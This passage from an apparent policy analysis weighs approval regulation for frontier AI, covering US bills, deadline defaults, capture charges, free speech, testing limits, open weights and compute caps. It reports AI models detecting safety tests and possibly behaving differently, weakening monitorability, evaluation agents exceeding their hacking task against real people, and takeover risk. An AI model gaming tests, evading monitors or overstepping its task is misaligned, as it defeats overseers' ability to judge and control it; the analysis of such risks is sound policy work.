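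Other bills range from modest to drastic. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Hawley called it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because Congress would have banned the listed systems in advance, officials would decide only whether a system had the listed traits.

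Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a planned Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later put it on hold, according to a second-hand report from Newsquawk (2026). Bills that have not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress, and Democrats will then control both houses.

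The table compares the main proposals. Only the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would apply a full public interest test.

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Test | Burden of proof | Who can refuse | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Large training run | Training, later release | Safety | Developer | Regulator | None stated | None stated |
| ControlAI | Training compute, data centre size or new application | Training and applications | Safety | Developer | Regulator | None stated | None stated |
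| Amodei, June | Training compute | Release | Safety | Not stated | Government | None stated | Safeguards against favouritism |
| Amodei, November | New frontier model | Training, internal use and release | Safety | Not stated | Government | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | Administrative process |
| FRONTIER Act, verifiers | Size of developer | Internal use and release | Public interest | Not stated | Nobody directly | Report every six months | None needed |
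| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training, internal use and release | Safety | Government | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing, then court |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent risk of a listed kind | Release or use | Safety, plus the harm of blocking | Government | Federal court | None reported | Court decides from the start |

### When a deadline passes

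An approval law also needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If silence means approval, as in the EU's rules for real-world tests, the applicant benefits from a slow or understaffed regulator, and may gain by sending thousands of pages shortly before the deadline. If silence means refusal, officials can block a project by doing nothing, without ever giving reasons that a court could examine.

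The better default when a regulator doesn't respond depends on whether the existing evidence favors release. On the earlier figures, an untested chemistry model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Releasing it automatically would cost society about $80 billion on average, while refusing it automatically would lose the $7.8 billion value of a good test. If the risk before testing were only 0.1%, automatic release would gain about $10 billion. A law could therefore let low-risk updates go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, but require explicit approval for a model with new and dangerous capabilities.

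Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go ahead unless the Secretary acts, and an order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. This suits an emergency power, because a forgotten order cannot keep a product off the market for years. But a model that can design nerve agents will be just as dangerous when the order lapses. The Secretary would have to make about four new findings a year to keep it off the market, and one missed renewal would allow its release.

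Either default works badly if officials are overworked. Tight deadlines may have made some FDA decisions worse, and an AI regulator would face the same pressure. A law could instead let officials extend a deadline once, if they publish their reasons, and then send the case to a court or a second panel. It could also allow a small trial with vetted users while the case was pending, if the trial could contain the danger.

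### The charge that leading labs want to shut out rivals

Critics of approval laws often say that leading companies want them because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised a similar objection to AI licensing in 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for it. Sacks would rely on product liability instead, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That would spare companies a costly wait for approval, but the threat of damages does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than it owns.

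Other critics want regulation but distrust the companies promoting it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that the government should not leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company may like a rule that slows everyone equally because it would keep its lead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

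Supporters can reply that the proposals exempt small companies. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be far below the thresholds for needing a licensed verifier. The requirement would more plausibly hurt a large newcomer. Suppose verification cost $50 million a year. A company can reach the $5 billion threshold with about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, and at that size it would spend 3% of its revenue on verification, compared with 0.1% for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. This disadvantage is small compared with the billions that frontier training costs.

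Anthropic's leaked bill does not fit the charge very well. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would probably ask for expensive, strictly licensed evaluators, whereas this bill would let evaluators certify themselves and make it hard to block anyone's model. Hashim thinks the bill reflects Anthropic's fear of an executive branch that had already targeted it. If so, Anthropic is still trying to shape the rules in its own interest, but by weakening them for everyone. The waiting period also counts somewhat against the charge, because it would most hurt a company whose new model would speed up its own research.

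The details of lobbying would provide better evidence. The charge would look much stronger if Anthropic or OpenAI opposed an exemption for smaller competitors, or a public fund to pay for those competitors' tests, and weaker if they supported strict duties that applied only to the largest companies. Once a law was in force, researchers could compare waiting times and refusals for large and small developers with similar test results, and count how many new companies built frontier models. The stalled Senate bill suggests that Anthropic has influence in Congress, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic used that influence against rivals.

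### Free speech and slow rulemaking

A US approval law would also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely challenges. The most serious First Amendment challenge is that the law imposes a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts nearly always reject such bans.

How far the First Amendment limits these laws depends largely on which parts of an AI system count as speech. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish encryption software. The courts treated source code that people read and discuss as speech, but not the machine-readable code that runs on a computer. The case is not binding precedent, but Mark and Scher infer from it that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and read, but not a model's weights, which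 nobody can read as an argument. It probably also protects text that people produce with a model, because the model is then a tool for their own speech.

A restriction on releasing weights would therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing a training method. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts would probably uphold a licensing process for models, even if they decided that it involved some speech, because it would count as an administrative restraint with procedures to protect the applicant.

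Those procedures could conflict with the usual design of approval regulation. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's leaked bill comes close to this, whereas ControlAI's licences put the burden on the developer and set no deadline. The Court has since been more lenient towards permits that do not depend on the content of speech. A regulator would say it was judging what a model can do, while a developer would say that refusing a model because it explains nerve agents is a judgement about content.

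Mark and Scher consider administrative law a larger obstacle to approval regulation than free speech protections. Because of the major questions doctrine, agencies probably cannot create an approval regime under existing laws. Even under a new law, an agency would usually have to publish each proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. AI may change a great deal in that time.

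Under the FRONTIER Act, the first mandatory assessments might begin 18 months or more after the bill became law. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers and would then need time to license the first one, after which the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. The department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

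Mark and Scher see little risk from companies claiming they were denied due process, but they advise regulators to define clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has spent a billion dollars on an approved training run has a much stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only filed an application. If the law treated approval to train as a promise of approval to release, the regulator would lose much of its freedom to refuse the finished model.

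## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Drug approval works partly because of the industry it governs. According to Carpenter and Ezell, it helps that the regulator can identify the product and the firms, measure the risks, and tell when development and testing are taking place, and that the industry is small and organised enough to make this practical. In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI had these features, but thought it could acquire them. By 2026, companies and their training runs had become easier to monitor, although it was harder to trust the tests.

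### What counts as one product

A drug regulator approves a molecule that stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so it can pool reports from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI products are much less stable. A company can change a model's risks by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by adding software that turns it into an agent, able to use tools and act for itself. A chemistry model may be fairly safe when it only answers questions, but much less safe when connected to a laboratory that makes compounds automatically.

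The US interventions in 2026 made this problem more obvious. Officials treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently, although the two shared an underlying model, so they were in effect regulating a combination of model, safeguards and users. That combination is a sensible thing to regulate, but companies change it all the time. If a company adds a filter in week three and a new tool in week six, reports of harm from the first month are about an earlier version of the product.

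Internal deployment is even harder to fit into case-by-case approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones and run them with far more computing power than outsiders can use. Researchers might switch to a better version within a week. A regulator could hardly approve each version, so it would do better to approve an activity, such as using models above a certain capability to do AI research.

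The law helped drug regulators by creating categories such as "Investigational New Drug". An AI law could likewise define what counts as a new product. For example, a company might need new approval if a change raised the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by a set amount, removed a safeguard or gave the model a new kind of access. This would solve much of the problem if the test measured those abilities well.

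### Which firms to regulate

The developers of frontier models are easy to identify. Belfield expected five to ten companies to matter, and the White House needed only six signatures for its accord in September 2026. Regulated companies also usually need staff who can deal with the agency. By 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had staff documenting how they assessed catastrophic risks, and by July 2026 OpenAI had technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions.

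The companies that build products on these models are a bigger problem. They may choose the filters and monitor the users, but Carpenter and Ezell note that they often lack the money, expertise and inside information to test a model properly. AI also has no equivalent of the network of doctors and insurers that makes an unapproved drug hard to sell. A regulator that dealt only with developers would miss a start-up that connected a chemistry model to an automated laboratory.

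### Tests that measure the risk

Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk was perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving frontier AI. Drug trials can count known injuries, such as liver damage, but AI tests had no equivalent.

This doubt has weakened for hacking. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Investigators can count such events, and testers can measure how often a model succeeds at similar tasks. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted biological weapons or for a lasting loss of control over a model.

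Evaluation awareness has strengthened the doubt. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for behaviour its developers did not intend. The model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

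That figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in ordinary use, would have no particular reason to behave worse after release. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves worse when it isn't being tested.

In the earlier example, the better test caught 90% of dangerous systems, and a test had to catch about 82% before a pass could justify approval. If just 9% of dangerous systems recognised the better test and behaved well during it, its detection rate would fall below 82%, and the regulator should then refuse even a model that passed.

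Monitoring a model in use, the obvious second safeguard, is also getting harder, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI's tests before release suggest that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the team expected. Approving a model on limited evidence and watching it closely afterwards is therefore riskier than it was in 2024.

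AI models can outgrow the tests used to measure them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that its early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model was close to exhausting METR's set of tasks. If a law had required approval for any model with a horizon above 20 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered Opus 4.6.

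METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A regulator would need a permanent team to write new tests, and could not yet leave much of that work to AI.

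Time horizons are also hard to convert into risks or benefits. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about real work at their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A regulator that relied on such projections could greatly overestimate a model's benefits.

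Testing for dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI could resume most evaluation work around the start of October. If approval had depended on the paused tests, applicants would have had to wait.

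### Whether officials can see the tests

Drug trials are hard to run in secret because hospitals, ethics boards and statisticians all take part, whereas AI developers can run tests on their own computers without anyone outside knowing. Even drug companies don't complete all the work they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

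METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic shows how much access an outsider can get. According to a METR statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided data on its training methods and computing, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, and let METR interview staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

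A regulator could see the evidence even if the public could not. But if it approved a model on evidence that only it and the company had seen, outsiders would find it hard to tell a sound decision from one made under the company's influence. Anthropic also gave METR access voluntarily, and a company with more to hide might have refused.

In a passage quoted by Lifland, Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" so they can check that its safety practices work as described. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, which shows that close supervision is possible on a large scale. Placing ten evaluators at each of eight AI companies would take only 80 people. The harder task would be finding evaluators who understand frontier training and do not hope to work for the company they inspect.

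### Whether officials can see development

Large training runs are difficult to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest could use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Training runs also depend on specialised chips, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits exports that could help build nuclear weapons, have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

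An inspector who watches data centres can see when a company trains a model, but much less of how the company improves it. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR attributes most of the speed-up that continues today to AI automation. Better methods, developed with AI's help, can make a model much more capable without a larger, more visible training run.

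Requiring approval before training may therefore control less than it seems to. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run, the main phase of training, by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if research continued meanwhile, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A six-week review would set the developer back little, but it would also do little to slow the technology. Belfield accepted in 2024 that basing approval on computing power would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, weakened the link between computing power and capability. Embedded evaluators could follow the research itself, which makes them more important than they seemed in 2024.

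### Speed and caseload

Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

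At this rate, the longest horizon would grow by about 12% during an 18-day review, which is how long the controls on Fable lasted, by about 77% during a 90-day review, and about 22-fold during a 16-month review like that of the British reactor. The regulator would still be approving a current model after 18 days, but the developer might already have a successor ready after 90.

The number of cases depends mostly on what triggers a review. The table assumes eight companies, about the middle of Belfield's range. Under the narrow trigger, each company starts two major training runs a year. Under the broad trigger, each company has two lines of models and releases a new version of each every two and a half months. It also makes one significant change to the tools or safeguards between versions, and needs separate approval to use each version internally. These figures are guesses meant to show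 the scale.

| Trigger | Cases a year | Open at once, 18-day reviews | Open at once, 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major training runs only | 16 | About 1 | 4 |
| Every significant update | About 230 | 11 | 57 |

If each open case needed ten full-time specialists, a regulator doing 90-day reviews would need about 40 specialists under the narrow trigger and 570 under the broad one. Either number is possible. China's regulator was clearing about 800 services a year in autumn 2026, though it asks narrower questions. But it would be hard to hire 570 people with the right skills away from the companies, and the total would rise with every new developer.

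The narrow trigger requires less work because it covers much less. It would have missed the reported weakness in Fable's safeguards, which did not involve a new training run. A better design might give major runs a full review and updates a short check, followed by a full review only if the check found a significant change. Ethics boards and China's regulator both save time in a similar way. Faster procedures cannot make up for poor measurement, however, because even the short check would need a test that remains valid as the model becomes more capable and that the model cannot recognise as a test.

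### Open weights and foreign developers

A company cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and train the model further. Carpenter and Ezell mention research on models that resist harmful modification, but it is not yet known how much this can help.

How a model is released should affect whether the regulator approves it, as well as the conditions of approval. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will try to use the chemistry model to cause a disaster and have the skill to succeed. If the company can see the requests and stop 19 out of 20 such attempts, the risk falls to 0.1%, below the earlier threshold of 0.2%. If it publishes the weights, nobody can stop the attempts, and the risk stays at 2%, ten times the threshold. The regulator should approve the service but not the release of the weights, unless releasing them would bring roughly ten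 times the benefit.

Publishing a model brings some extra benefit, because researchers can study it and small firms can adapt it without asking permission. But the regulator would need to determine how the model behaves with its safeguards removed before it is published.

A national regulator also has no power over a developer abroad, even if its own citizens can download the weights that developer publishes. Strict rules at home might also push some developers to move. Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States but tightened them over time. They still think common standards matter far more for AI than for drugs, because harm from AI can spread easily across borders.

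China is the foreign rival that matters most to the United States. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has room for some delay because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. This advantage should grow as AI does more of the research, because computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers. Parrack also considers what could go wrong, such as China pooling its computing power when the US could not, or export controls failing.

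AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. These arguments come from people who want a slowdown, but they make sense for short delays. An 18-day review before release would use up little of a lead that the project's researchers put at several months, especially if the company could keep training in the meantime. If companies had to wait a long time before using each model to help build the next, the delays would add up and take much more of the lead.

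### Limits on computing instead of safety cases

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants the government to slow AI development but opposes using safety cases to do so for now. Westover (2026) describes this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop development until it had addressed their concerns.

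Westover mainly objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to say yes, and dangerous development would probably continue "with a stamp of approval". Without an accepted standard, regulators could also favour some companies over others. Westover adds that a regime which examines only deployments does not address the theft of models and research, and may act too late.

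The project would rather restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that the government cap the share spent on capabilities research. In one illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think even this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the year to set up something more lasting.

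Another option is a deployment lag, under which companies may use only older models for AI research. Amodei's waiting period is a short version of this. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that combining the two would be ideal.

A cap has two advantages over a safety case. Auditors can measure a share of computing more easily than the probability of a disaster. The same limit also applies to every company, so officials can't easily use it to punish one they dislike. The disputes over broadcast licences and the secrecy of the American interventions in 2026 make this a strong argument for a cap.

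But caps also require judgement, because auditors must decide what counts as capabilities research, and a company could describe some of it as safety work. Under the project's proposal, companies would have to publish most of the research they count as safety work, so that disguised capabilities research would also help their competitors. Companies might also use outside customers to produce training data. These problems look easier than judging a safety case, but a regulator would still need people inside the companies.

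In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines where the computing for safety research should come from, using a model of a regulator that limits both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also reduced capabilities research. This weakens the case for a cap somewhat, but the model rules out long delays from the start, so it cannot show that a long delay would be useless. The figures also depend on assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured.

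More fundamentally, a cap doesn't require anyone to examine individual models. A company that kept within its 15% could release the chemistry model without anyone checking whether it explained nerve agents. A government could reasonably want both a cap, to give society more time, and an approval process, to decide what a company may do with the model it has built.

The AI Futures Project partly agrees. *How to pace the US frontier*, published a few months before Westover's article, says the project's best guess at the ideal regime is a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. A cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit slows companies most when the danger is greatest. Unlike a cap, a risk limit also gives companies a reason to take particular precautions, such as withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor.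 The project doubts that governments can run such a regime well yet.

The project suggests, as an example, a very high limit of about 1% existential risk a month for each company. With three companies over 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The project thinks a race at full speed could carry a 75% risk, and that a much stricter American limit might let China overtake. This is an extreme form of the "rival will build it anyway" argument. Under the chemistry model's 0.2% threshold, a regulator should refuse even one month of development at this level of risk by one company.

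### What favours approval

Westover's objections apply to some designs more than others. A regulator can make protection against theft a condition of approval, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and can require permission before training or internal use as well as before release. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator also has reason to refuse when there is no convincing safety case. But Westover predicts that pressure would keep regulators from refusing. The FDA's approval of aducanumab shows that this can happen. However, the US government took one leading model off the market in 2026 and held back another, with weaker legal powers than an approval law would give it.

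The practical case for approval is also stronger than it was in 2024. There are still few frontier developers, their largest training runs are visible, and METR has shown that independent evaluators can work inside a company. A regulator could start where the evidence is strongest, with hacking and models that stay on the company's servers. There is much less evidence on biological weapons, loss of control and models with published weights, and a cap on computing could give researchers time to develop better tests for these.

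Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules first, which is roughly how drug regulation developed. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the government could not veto new drugs until the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and a series of crises. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is at a similar early stage and does not require companies to get the state's permission. *Trust but Verify* explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to verify their claims.

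Such a law could gradually supply what an approval regime needs, including records of incidents, tested methods and experienced inspectors, but this would take time. Drug regulators had decades to learn, and each bad drug harmed mainly the people who took it. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might occur before regulators have learned enough, and might leave a situation that is hard to escape.
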